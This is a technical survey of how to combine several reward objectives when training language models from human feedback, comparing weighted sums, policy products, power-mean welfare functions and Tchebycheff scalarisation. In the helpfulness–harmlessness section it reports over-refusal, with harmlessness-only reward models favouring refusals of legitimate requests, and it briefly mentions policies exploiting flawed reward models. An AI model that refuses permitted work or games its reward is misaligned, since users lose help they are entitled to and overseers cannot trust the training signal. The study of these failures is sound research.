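# Non-linear aggregation of several objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback

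## Training a language model on several rewards with a weighted sum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to give higher scores to the responses people would prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well.

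Most developers want a model to meet several objectives. A chat assistant should be helpful, it should not assist with crimes, and it may also have to be brief or funny. If each objective has its own score, developers must combine the scores into the single number that training needs, and they usually do this with a weighted sum. Rules from welfare economics, the study of how to judge outcomes that affect several people, instead give more weight to low scores.

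### From comparisons to a score

Researchers treat a language model as a policy, a probability distribution over possible responses y to a prompt x. To collect preference data, they show a rater two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that these judgements are often easier to obtain than answers written by experts.

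The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater choosing y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

When two responses have equal rewards, a rater is equally likely to choose either. With a gap of 1, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing the higher-reward response, and with a gap of 2, an 88% chance. A reward model is a network that estimates r, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the raters' actual choices under the formula.

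The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change any predicted choice. The comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the scale, but this causes no problem when there is only one reward.

### The training objective and its solution

A policy trained only to raise the score would soon produce text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model is no longer accurate. It might also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training:

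maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) treats this objective as the problem shared by the main training algorithms. Two of them, PPO and GRPO, sample responses from the current policy, score them, and raise the probability of those that score well.

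The objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and put the result back into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is π = π_r.

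The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better one gets 73% of their combined probability at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model, and training only approximates the optimal policy.

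Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(π/π_ref). The normalizing term Z(x) cancels because the formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards.

### Why each objective has its own comparisons

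Asking raters for one overall verdict can produce contradictory data that no single score can fit. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) explains that two raters may agree that one response is more helpful and the other less harmful, but still give opposite overall labels because they weigh the two qualities differently. Overall verdicts are also harder to give. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses the example of two essays, which people find easier to compare on clarity or novelty than as wholes. In addition, a developer who has only an overall score cannot later change the balance between the qualities it combines.

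Anthropic collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness early on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked some crowdworkers to seek help with text-based tasks and pick the more helpful response at each turn. They asked others to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as planning a bank robbery, and to pick the more harmful response. A reward model trained mainly on one of the two datasets did much worse than chance on the other. It would have scored near chance if the objectives were unrelated, so the objectives conflicted on these data.

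*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives the example of a request about email that could be an innocent question or an attempt to invade someone's privacy. The reward model trained only on harmlessness data scored a refusal higher than an informative answer, while the one trained only on helpfulness data scored the answer higher. A model trained on both kinds of data also scored the answer higher than the refusal, but it gave the answer a lower score than the helpfulness model did.

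The same study covered 54 reward models from two families of small language models. On test requests that deserve an answer despite looking dangerous, the models trained only for harmlessness ranked the answer above the refusal in about 6% of cases. Where refusal was right, they were correct almost 99% of the time. Models trained on the mixture often did worse than the better of the two single-objective models. Of the cases that at least one single-objective model judged correctly, the mixed models got 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. Those percentages somewhat overstate the harm from mixing, because a model that nearly always favours refusal gets some cases right without distinguishing between requests. Bai and colleagues were more optimistic about mixing because their reward models handled both kinds of data better as they grew, up to 52 billion parameters.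 So a single mixed score is feasible, at least in large models, but it fixes the balance between the objectives before anyone has seen the result.

### The reward vector and the weighted sum

When each of m objectives has its own reward model, each response receives a reward vector (r₁, …, r_m). Averaging these vectors over prompts and the policy's responses gives a reward vector for the policy.

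Vectors have no natural order from worst to best. Suppose four policies have average helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 1). The policy at (1, 1) is a poor choice because (2, 2) is higher on both objectives. Among the other three, switching to a policy that scores higher on one objective lowers the score on the other. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another, and the reward vectors of all such policies form the Pareto front. Pareto optimality excludes policies like the one at (1, 1), but it does not rank the points on the front.

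The weighted sum makes that choice through a list of weights w₁, …, w_m, none negative and all adding up to one:

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_m r_m(x, y).

Training then proceeds as it would with a single reward. If every weight is positive, the best policy under this objective is Pareto optimal, provided that the KL penalty counts against each objective's score. This is because a policy that did better on one objective and no worse on the rest would have a higher weighted sum.

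A weighted sum is still the usual way to train a language model on several rewards. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) describes reducing the rewards to a single score, with static or changing weights, as common practice, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls the weighted sum the dominant practical workaround. Liang and colleagues object, however, that reward models differ in scale and calibration. If helpfulness scores spread over ten points and harmlessness scores over one, equal weights give helpfulness most of the influence. Lu and Jiang document runs in which some objectives improve while another gets worse.

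The basic weighted-sum method needs a new training run for every choice of weights, and small changes in the weights can change the resulting model a lot. A developer who wants to offer many trade-offs therefore has to train many models.

### Combining policies instead of retraining

The closed-form solution offers a way round the retraining. Put the weighted sum into it:

π_w(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_m r_m)/β),

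where ∝ means "equal up to rescaling". Since the weights add up to one, π_ref is the same as π_ref to the power w₁, times π_ref to the power w₂, and so on. The exponential of a sum is likewise a product of exponentials. Gathering the terms that belong to each objective gives

π_w ∝ (π_ref · exp(r₁/β))^w₁ × … × (π_ref · exp(r_m/β))^w_m ∝ π₁^w₁ × … × π_m^w_m.

Each πᵢ is the optimal policy for objective i alone. The optimal policy for the weighted sum is therefore the weighted product of these policies, as long as they all share the same reference policy and the same β.

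For example, suppose a borderline request has only three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpful policy | Harmless policy | Product, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 3 | 4% | 71% | 27% |
| Full answer | 3 | 0 | 71% | 4% | 27% |
| Careful partial answer | 2 | 2 | 26% | 26% | 45% |

The careful answer becomes the most likely response even though it is not the most probable one under either policy. Averaging the two policies' probabilities would have given it a probability of 26%. Multiplying them favours responses that are reasonably probable under every policy over those with a probability near zero under any one of them.

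*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the formula into a procedure called multi-objective decoding (MOD). MOD trains one model per objective. To generate text, it runs all the models side by side and scores each candidate next token (a word or piece of a word) by the weighted sum of the models' logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. It then picks the token with the highest total. Changing the weights changes only this sum, so tracing the trade-off between two objectives in steps of 0.1 takes two training runs instead of the eleven needed to retrain for each set of weights.

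MOD requires all the models to be in memory at once and to share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The formula also applies to whole responses, whereas MOD chooses one token at a time, and choosing the best token at each step may not produce the response with the highest product. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may hurt performance, but MOD still did well in their tests. With three 7-billion-parameter models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and equal weights, it achieved 12.8% more overall reward than a method that merges the models' parameters. It fell behind full retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour. Shi and colleagues also warn that higher reward alone is not enough to justify a method, because they could not measure how far MOD's output had moved from the reference policy.

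*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) presented the parameter-merging method of the same name. It also starts from one model per objective, but takes a weighted average of the models' parameters, producing a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of the original models. The models must have the same architecture and start from the same pretrained network. On two summarisation tasks, the method's trade-offs were close to those from retraining, slightly worse for news articles and slightly better for Reddit posts. Rame and colleagues justify the averaging with working hypotheses that they checked by experiment, rather than with a formula like the product rule. Shi and colleagues later proved that, under the usual KL penalty, sometimes no such average gives the optimal policy.

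Both methods are now standard baselines; *LLMdoctor* (2026) still compares against them, along with reinforcement learning on a weighted sum. Liang and colleagues build on the product formula in PRISM, which stores the single-objective policies as different learned prefixes to one shared model. PRISM also divides the product by a policy trained on failures of every kind, so that the combined policy avoids those failures. On science questions, with rewards for correctness and format, PRISM beat the best competing method by 17.8 points with one small model but by only 0.6 with another.

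### What a non-linear rule gives up

All of this depends on adding the rewards. The exponential of w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ splits into one factor for each objective, but the exponential of the lower of r₁ and r₂, for example, does not. Xiong and Singh likewise observe that among power means, the family of welfare functions that includes the weighted sum, only the weighted sum gives an optimal policy that is a simple formula in the single-objective policies. The scores also have no fixed zero point, which adds to the difficulty. A constant added to one objective's scores cancels out of a weighted sum when the probabilities are rescaled, but it can change which of two scores is lower.

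A non-linear rule thus gives up the known way of changing the trade-off that takes the least computation. In the example above, scoring each response by its lower score gives 0, 0 and 2, and raises the careful answer's share from 45% to 79%. But the equally weighted sum produces exactly the same policy if β drops from 1 to 0.25. To justify its use, a non-linear rule has to achieve something that different weights or a weaker penalty could not.

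## The welfare functions used to combine scores

Economists use welfare functions to turn a list of individual welfare levels into one number. The same formulas can combine a language model's scores if each objective is treated as a person and its reward as that person's welfare level.

### The weighted power mean

Most of these functions belong to one family. For weights w₁, …, w_m that add up to one, the weighted power mean of a reward vector is

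M = (w₁r₁^p + … + w_m r_m^p)^(1/p).

The formula raises each score to the power p, takes the weighted average, and then undoes the power. At p = 1 the powers have no effect and M is the weighted sum. At p = 0 the exponent 1/p has no value, but as p approaches 0 the formula approaches the weighted product

r₁^w₁ × … × r_m^w_m,

which economists call Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest score, so maximising it becomes the worst-case objective. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, note that the weights no longer matter at this extreme. An objective with a weight of 1% then counts as much as one with a weight of 99%.

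Values of p above 1 give more weight to higher scores, so a developer who wants balance chooses a p of 1 or less. The family also requires positive scores, so its results depend on where zero falls on each reward model's scale.

If all the scores are equal, M equals that score for every p. If they differ, M falls as p falls but stays between the lowest and highest scores. A power mean with p below 1 therefore works like a weighted average with a deduction for unequal scores.

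Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, while another scores 0.5 and 0.45. With equal weights, the power means are:

| p | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 0.481 | 0.475 |
| 0.8 | 0.462 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.475 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 0.300 | 0.474 |
| −1 | 0.180 | 0.474 |
| −∞ (worst case) | 0.100 | 0.450 |

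The weighted sum is higher for the lopsided response, but the balanced response ranks first once p drops below about 0.87. The balanced response's value barely changes until p is far below zero, because its two scores are so close together. Almost all of the change in the gap between the responses comes from the fall in the lopsided response's value.

### How lowering p moves effort to lagging objectives

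Training improves a policy in small steps, so it matters how much M rises when one score rises slightly. Call the sum inside the brackets S, so that M = S^(1/p). A small increase in rᵢ changes S at the rate wᵢ · p · rᵢ^(p−1), and a change in S changes M at the rate (1/p) · S^(1/p − 1). In the product of the two rates, the p and the 1/p cancel. Since S^(1/p − 1) equals M^(1−p), the result is

marginal weight of objective i = wᵢ · (rᵢ/M)^(p−1).

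At p = 1 the bracketed factor equals 1, so the marginal weight is wᵢ whatever the scores are. When p is below 1 the exponent is negative, so an objective that scores below M gets a marginal weight above wᵢ, and one that scores above M gets a marginal weight below wᵢ.

For the response at (0.9, 0.1), the marginal weights of helpfulness and harmlessness are both 0.5 at p = 1. They are 0.33 and 1 at p = 0.5, and 0.17 and 1.5 under Nash welfare. At p = −1 they are 0.02 and 1.62, so a small gain in harmlessness is worth 81 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. A weighted sum with weights in the same ratio would make the same trade-offs near this point. But the power mean's marginal weights change with the scores, and they return to 0.5 each if harmlessness catches up with helpfulness.

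*Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) shows that as a score approaches zero, its marginal weight in the formula grows without limit if p is at least 0 and below 1, but approaches a finite value if p is negative. Nash welfare (p = 0) is therefore very sensitive to small errors near zero. For example, if helpfulness is 0.9 and an error moves the harmlessness score from 0.01 to 0.02, Nash welfare rises by 41%. In Cousins's simulations of two groups, one with an average value of only 0.001, estimates based on 100 samples per group were least reliable near p = 0.

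### The axioms behind power means

Many other functions could also give more weight to low scores. The main argument for power means is that only they satisfy a short list of conditions. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) states these conditions for people or groups who each have a non-negative level of welfare.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
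| Strict monotonicity | When nobody is at zero, raising anyone's welfare raises the aggregate. |
| Symmetry | Exchanging people's welfare levels together with their weights changes nothing. |
| Continuity | Small changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking of outcomes. |
| Independence of unconcerned agents | If some people fare equally well under two options, their level does not affect which option ranks higher. |
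| Independence of common scale | Multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number does not change the ranking. |
| Multiplicative linearity | Doubling everyone's welfare doubles the aggregate, and likewise for other factors. |
| Unit scale | If everyone has a welfare of 1, the aggregate is 1. |
| Pigou–Dalton transfer principle | If two outcomes have the same average and everyone is at least as close to it in one of them, that outcome is at least as good. |

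Economists had used most of these axioms for decades, and Cousins added multiplicative linearity and unit scale. The first five axioms in the table imply that the aggregate is an increasing function of a sum, in which each person contributes a power or the logarithm of their welfare. The sum follows from independence of unconcerned agents, which makes each person's contribution separable from everyone else's. Independence of common scale limits the contributions to powers and logarithms. Multiplicative linearity and unit scale fix the outer function, so the aggregate must be a weighted power mean, and the Pigou–Dalton principle restricts p to 1 or less.

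The worst-case objective is a limit of functions that satisfy these axioms, but it violates strict monotonicity, because raising the better of two scores from 0.9 to 1 doesn't change the minimum. The weighted sum satisfies all eight axioms, so although they allow a non-linear rule, they are not a reason to prefer one.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi published an aggregation theorem in 1955 that supports the weighted sum. Suppose that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, and that a planner acting for everyone does too. Suppose also that the planner prefers one gamble to another whenever everyone does, and is indifferent whenever everyone is. The theorem shows that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, appeal to this theorem when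 they make the population's average utility the target of RLHF. They add that the additive form has predominated in welfare economics since Harsanyi's result.

A coin toss shows how other power means conflict with Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose the two scores are utilities, and a planner must choose between a certain outcome of (0.5, 0.5) and a fair toss between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Both options give each objective an expected score of 0.5, so under Harsanyi's conditions the planner should be indifferent. But a planner who averages Nash welfare over the two results values the toss at only 0.3. A planner who averages the scores first and then applies Nash welfare values both options at 0.5, but this puts the toss above either of its possible results, each worth 0.3, which nobody who maximises expected utility would do. An equally weighted sum gives 0.5 in every case.

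One objection is that chances can matter morally in themselves. If two patients need the same kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them, even though one patient will go without either way. A planner who agrees has a reason to value the toss above either result, and so to reject Harsanyi's assumption about how planners rank gambles.

The theorem also doesn't determine which utilities to add. For outcomes that don't involve chance, Nash welfare gives the same ranking as the weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores. If those logarithms were the right utilities, Harsanyi's theorem would support adding them and then averaging over chance. It gives no special support to adding the raw outputs of reward models, because the difference between two outputs predicts how often raters will choose one response over the other, which need not match how anyone would value a gamble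 between them.

### Whether fairness between people carries over to objectives

Xiong and Singh assume that the social-choice axioms apply to objectives as well as people, but they do not argue for this. The assumption is plausible for some of the axioms. Monotonicity, for example, requires only that a response be better if it is more helpful and equally good in every other way, which is usually true.

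The transfer principle is much harder to carry over from people to objectives. It appeals because people live separate lives. If a plan makes one person miserable so that another can be very happy, the miserable person gains nothing from that happiness and has a complaint against the plan. A low score can't wrong an objective such as humour in this way. The reader of a response also receives all its qualities together, so more of one can make up for less of another. Yet the transfer principle, applied to objectives with equal weights, implies that moving a tenth of a point from helpfulness to humour never makes a response worse if humour still scores no higher than helpfulness afterwards. A user with a tax question would probably find the response worse after such a change.

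Independence of unconcerned agents is doubtful for objectives too. It implies that the best trade-off between brevity and humour is the same whether or not the answer is correct. In practice, a short wrong answer may need quite different changes from a short right one.

Another difficulty is that a developer decides how many objectives there are, whereas the number of people in a group is given. Suppose a response scores 0.5 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, with equal weights. The developer then divides harmlessness into avoiding violence, which scores 0.8, and protecting privacy, which scores 0.2, and splits its weight equally between them. The weighted sum stays at 0.5, but Nash welfare falls to 0.447 and the worst score falls to 0.2, even though the response is the same.

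One reply to these doubts appeals to diminishing returns instead of fairness. Going from a useless answer to a passable one may help a user more than going from a good answer to an excellent one. If so, a gain should count for more when the score is low, and a power mean with p below 1 has this effect. But this is an empirical claim about particular qualities, and returns may diminish quickly for brevity and hardly at all for accuracy, while a power mean applies the same exponent to every objective. Diminishing returns therefore better support applying a separate curve to each score and adding the results, which also fits Harsanyi's theorem.

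Another reply is that some failures are unacceptable however good the rest of the response is. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are unacceptable even if they are clear and complete. Nash welfare and power means with negative p seem to capture this, since they fall to zero when any score does. But they treat every objective this way, including helpfulness. In the earlier example of a borderline request, the refusal scored 0 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, while the full answer scored 3 and 0, so Nash welfare and the worst-case objective both give zero to both responses. If the request is for a nerve agent, the refusal is plainly better, but no choice of positive weights can make either rule prefer it. A weighted sum with more weight on harmlessness does prefer it. A developer can also set a minimum score for harmlessness alone and maximise helpfulness subject to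 it.

The original argument from fairness applies when each reward represents a different group of people, since only groups of people can be treated unfairly. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematical framework whether a "stakeholder" is a demographic group or an abstract difference in values.

### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Engineers developed another way of favouring the worst objective, which measures how far each score falls short of an ideal. Tchebycheff scalarisation takes its name from the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, write it for quantities to be minimised. For rewards, the signs change and the developer minimises

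the largest of w₁(z₁ − r₁), …, w_m(z_m − r_m).

The list (z₁, …, z_m) is the ideal point. Each zᵢ is the best value that objective i could reach if the others did not matter, or slightly more. Usually no policy reaches all these values at once, because the objectives conflict. The formula scores a policy only by its largest weighted shortfall from these values.

With an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights, the response at (0.9, 0.1) has weighted shortfalls of 0.05 and 0.45. The response at (0.5, 0.45) has weighted shortfalls of 0.25 and 0.275, and wins because its largest shortfall is smaller. When the weights are all equal and the ideal values are all equal, as here, Tchebycheff scalarisation ranks responses in the same way as the worst-case objective. Otherwise the two can disagree, because Tchebycheff scalarisation compares each score with the best achievable score for that objective.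 For example, a humour score of 0.3 is low, but its shortfall is small if the best achievable score is 0.35.

With an ideal point, adding a constant to every score for one objective also does not change the shortfall, because the ideal value rises by the same amount. Multiplying the scores by a constant still changes the result unless the developer adjusts that objective's weight to compensate.

Weights mean something different here than in a weighted sum. Lin and colleagues explain that, under mild conditions, the best solution makes all the weighted shortfalls equal. If harmlessness has twice the weight of helpfulness, it ends up with half the shortfall. They also cite an older theorem that every Pareto optimal solution can be reached with some choice of weights.

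The drawback of taking a maximum is that it creates a kink where two shortfalls are tied. A tiny change there can switch the optimizer entirely from improving one objective to improving the other. The best solutions are usually at such ties, so ordinary gradient methods can swing back and forth near them. For well-behaved (convex) problems, Lin and colleagues report that halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of steps needed, compared with doubling it for smooth functions. Language-model training is not convex, so these rates are only a rough guide.

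Their smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces the maximum with

μ · log(exp(w₁(z₁ − r₁)/μ) + … + exp(w_m(z_m − r_m)/μ)),

where μ is a positive number that controls the smoothing. The largest term dominates the sum when μ is small. The result is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most μ · log m, which is about 0.07 for two objectives and μ = 0.1.

The smooth form gives every objective some of the pressure. In the same example with μ = 0.1, harmlessness receives 98% of the pressure for the response at (0.9, 0.1), but 56% for the more balanced response, because its two shortfalls are nearly equal. A larger μ spreads the pressure more evenly, and when μ is very large the formula behaves much like a weighted sum. So μ plays a similar role to p, and the developer has to choose it.

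### Who chooses p and the weights

Adding more axioms can narrow the choice of p, but people may disagree about which to add. In the 2023 paper, Cousins considers requiring that raising one person's welfare always improves the aggregate, even if somebody else is at zero. This holds only if p is above 0, which excludes Nash welfare. Another possible requirement is that the aggregate goes to zero whenever anyone's welfare does, but this holds only if p is 0 or below, so no power mean satisfies both.

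Cousins also considers limiting how far one very high value can raise the aggregate, which requires p to be negative. The motivation is Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being who gets so much pleasure from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. In language model training, a flawed reward model that lets the policy earn absurdly high scores would have a similar effect. With equal weights and p = −1, if one score is 0.5, the aggregate stays below 1 however high the other score is. Cousins does not claim that the axioms identify one ideal p, and accepts that some of the variation reflects real differences in moral values.

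Kim and colleagues observe that most research takes p as given, although a small change in p sometimes produces a very different policy. They propose showing decision-makers a small portfolio of policies. For any p, at least one policy in the portfolio should achieve a chosen fraction of the best possible aggregate for that p. The algorithm starts with a p low enough that the best policy for it also achieves this fraction for every lower p. It then searches for a higher p up to which the same policy still achieves the fraction, finds the best policy for that new p, and repeats until it reaches p = 1.

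In a public-health example, in which staff with a limited budget decide whom to contact, Kim and colleagues needed only three policies to guarantee 60% of the best aggregate. Staff could then compare how each policy affected people of different ages and levels of education, which is easier than debating the value of p. But 60% is a loose guarantee, and a stricter one requires more policies. The search must also solve a new optimisation problem for each value of p it tries. For a language model, each problem could require another training run, although the algorithm can also choose among existing policies.

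Pardeshi and colleagues try to infer p and the weights from a decision-maker's past choices. The data can be numerical ratings of overall welfare or, more realistically, comparisons between two options whose effects on each person are known. They prove that the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people if the weights are known, and slightly faster than the number of people if they are not. A developer with three or four objectives would have few parameters to learn.

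However, a single comparison cannot separate the effect of p from that of the weights. Someone who prefers (0.5, 0.45) to (0.9, 0.1) might have equal weights and a p below 0.87, or might use a plain weighted sum with a weight below 0.467 on the first objective. A second comparison, with the scores swapped between the objectives, can distinguish these explanations. If the person also prefers (0.45, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9), no weighted sum can explain both choices, because each objective would need a weight below 0.467 and the weights must add up to one.

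The experiments used data from an American non-profit that distributes donated food. An earlier project had estimated how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, valued each possible destination for a donation. Pardeshi and colleagues then set a value of p and random weights, generated noisy judgements from them, and tested whether their method could recover both. When the judgements were ratings and the true p was 2.72, the estimates became more accurate with more data and less noise. When the judgements were comparisons and the true p was −1.62, the estimates of p varied more, possibly because changing a negative p has less effect on the predicted choices. This makes it harder to learn how strongly people favour the worst score. Since the judgements were simulated, the experiments do not show which p real decision-makers use.

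*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, presents learned aggregation rules and portfolios as two ways to deal with the choice of parameters. It also describes a method, used by Xiong and Singh, that learns the weights by looking at which objective a rater chooses to comment on. The method assumes that people comment more often on the objectives they care about. That may be wrong when an important quality is hard to judge or rarely causes trouble. For example, raters might mention clarity far more often than safety because few of the responses they saw were unsafe.

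## What the functions need from reward models

Favouring the lower of two scores makes sense only if 0.5 for helpfulness is about as good as 0.5 for harmlessness. Training reward models on comparisons does not guarantee this.

### Arbitrary zeros and unequal scales

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward model can add a different constant C(x) for every prompt and fit the comparisons equally well, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Collecting more comparisons doesn't determine these constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimated rewards converge to the true ones only up to an additive constant.

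In practice, zero can fall almost anywhere in a reward model's range of scores. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) used a reward model whose scores ran from about −10 to +3. The researchers counted a response as harmless if it scored at least −3 and as helpful if it scored above −2, so a response that scored −1 counted as both.

The scale is less arbitrary, because a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance that a rater chooses the higher-scoring response. But the gap measures how consistently raters choose, not how much the difference matters. If raters nearly always agree about which response is more harmful but often disagree about which is funnier, the harmlessness scores will spread over a wider range, even if users care just as much about humour. Rewards from other sources don't share this unit. For example, a program that checks whether code runs returns 0 or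 1.

Two reward models can also differ by more than a constant and a multiplier. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when people's preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the best-fitting rewards depend on which responses the raters saw.

### How shifts and rescaling change a ranking

The two responses from the previous section, at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.45), show how much this matters. With equal weights, the three main rules give:

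| Change to the harmlessness scores | Weighted sum | Nash welfare | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 vs 0.475 | 0.300 vs 0.474 | 0.10 vs 0.45 |
| Add 1 | 1.000 vs 0.975 | 0.995 vs 0.851 | 0.90 vs 0.50 |
| Multiply by 10 | 0.950 vs 2.500 | 0.949 vs 1.500 | 0.90 vs 0.50 |

Adding 1 to every harmlessness score doesn't change the choices the reward model predicts. The lopsided response stays ahead on the weighted sum, but it moves from behind to ahead on both Nash welfare and the worst score. Multiplying the harmlessness scores by 10 reverses the weighted-sum ranking but doesn't change the Nash ranking.

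| Rule | Add a constant to one objective | Multiply one objective by a positive constant |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Ranking never changes | Ranking can change |
| Nash welfare | Ranking can change | Ranking never changes |
| Worst-case objective | Ranking can change | Ranking can change |

In a weighted sum, adding a constant to one objective's scores changes every response's total by the same amount. Multiplying one objective's scores by 10 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 10, so a developer can undo it by dividing the weight by 10.

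Nash welfare ranks responses by the ratios between their scores. The balanced response ranks higher because its harmlessness score is 4.5 times the lopsided response's, while the lopsided response's helpfulness score is only 1.8 times as high. Multiplying both harmlessness scores by 10 preserves their ratio, but adding 1 to both shrinks it to 1.3, which puts the lopsided response ahead. Rescaling can still change the trained policy. Multiplying the harmlessness scores by 10 increases the aggregate by a factor of about 3.2, which has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient β by 3.2.

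For the worst-case objective, either change can alter which score is lowest. Power means with other values of p below 1 are also sensitive to both changes.

The constants C(x) make this harder to correct because they can vary between prompts. Under the worst-case objective, they could make harmlessness the lowest score on one prompt and helpfulness the lowest on the next, for reasons unrelated to the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and the median "meaningless" when reward models have different constants.

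### Choosing a zero point

One repair is to assume, as Xiong and Singh do, that every objective has the same expected reward under a known base policy. This gives each objective a definite zero, but it also treats the base policy as equally good at everything. A policy that explains things well but tells bad jokes would still get equal average scores for helpfulness and humour. The assumption is also about an average over prompts, so it doesn't by itself determine the constant for each prompt.

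Eisenstein and colleagues instead change how the reward model learns. They add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pushes the rewards towards opposite sides of zero. Rewards of 6 and 4 would move towards 1 and −1. The penalty acts on each prompt separately, and it suits their purpose of combining several reward models that all measured the same quality. Even then, taking the minimum worked less well than their other ways of combining the scores. The penalty is less suitable for combining different objectives. In Bai and colleagues' data, the harmlessness comparisons came from attempts to provoke the model, so both responses in a pair might be bad. A reward of zero would then mean a much worse response on harmlessness than on helpfulness.

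A developer can also subtract the score of a reference response from the score of each response to the same prompt. The constant C(x) appears in both scores, so it cancels. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. A refusal isn't helpful, so for helpfulness they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the original model, before reinforcement learning, and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. This method assumes that the two references are equally acceptable, which is a value judgement, but people can read the reference responses and dispute it. Most of the original model's helpfulness scores are negative after the subtraction, so a power mean still can't use them directly.

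### Standardised, bounded and clipped scores

Standardising an objective's scores, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, removes both the constant and the scale. This assumes that one standard deviation of harmlessness is worth the same as one of helpfulness, and that an average response is equally good on both. Neither assumption is likely to hold if nearly all the responses are safe and only a few are helpful. Standardising also typically makes around half of the scores negative.

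Mapping scores onto a range from 0 to 1 removes negative values. If the lowest observed score is set to 0 and the highest to 1, one extreme score can push all the others into a narrow part of the range. The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−r)) avoids this, but its output still depends on the arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores. A reward of −2 becomes 0.12, but if the reward model had added 2 to every score, the same response would get 0.5. The output has a clear meaning only if r is the response's score minus the score of a reference response. It is then the predicted probability that a rater would prefer the response to the reference, and Wang and colleagues base their log-sigmoid transformation on this probability.

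Two scores can share a range and still not be comparable. Suppose one objective is the output of a safety classifier and the other is the length of an answer divided by 500 words. Both could run from 0 to 1, but a safety score of 0.5 might be alarming, while a length score of 0.5 (250 words) is fine.

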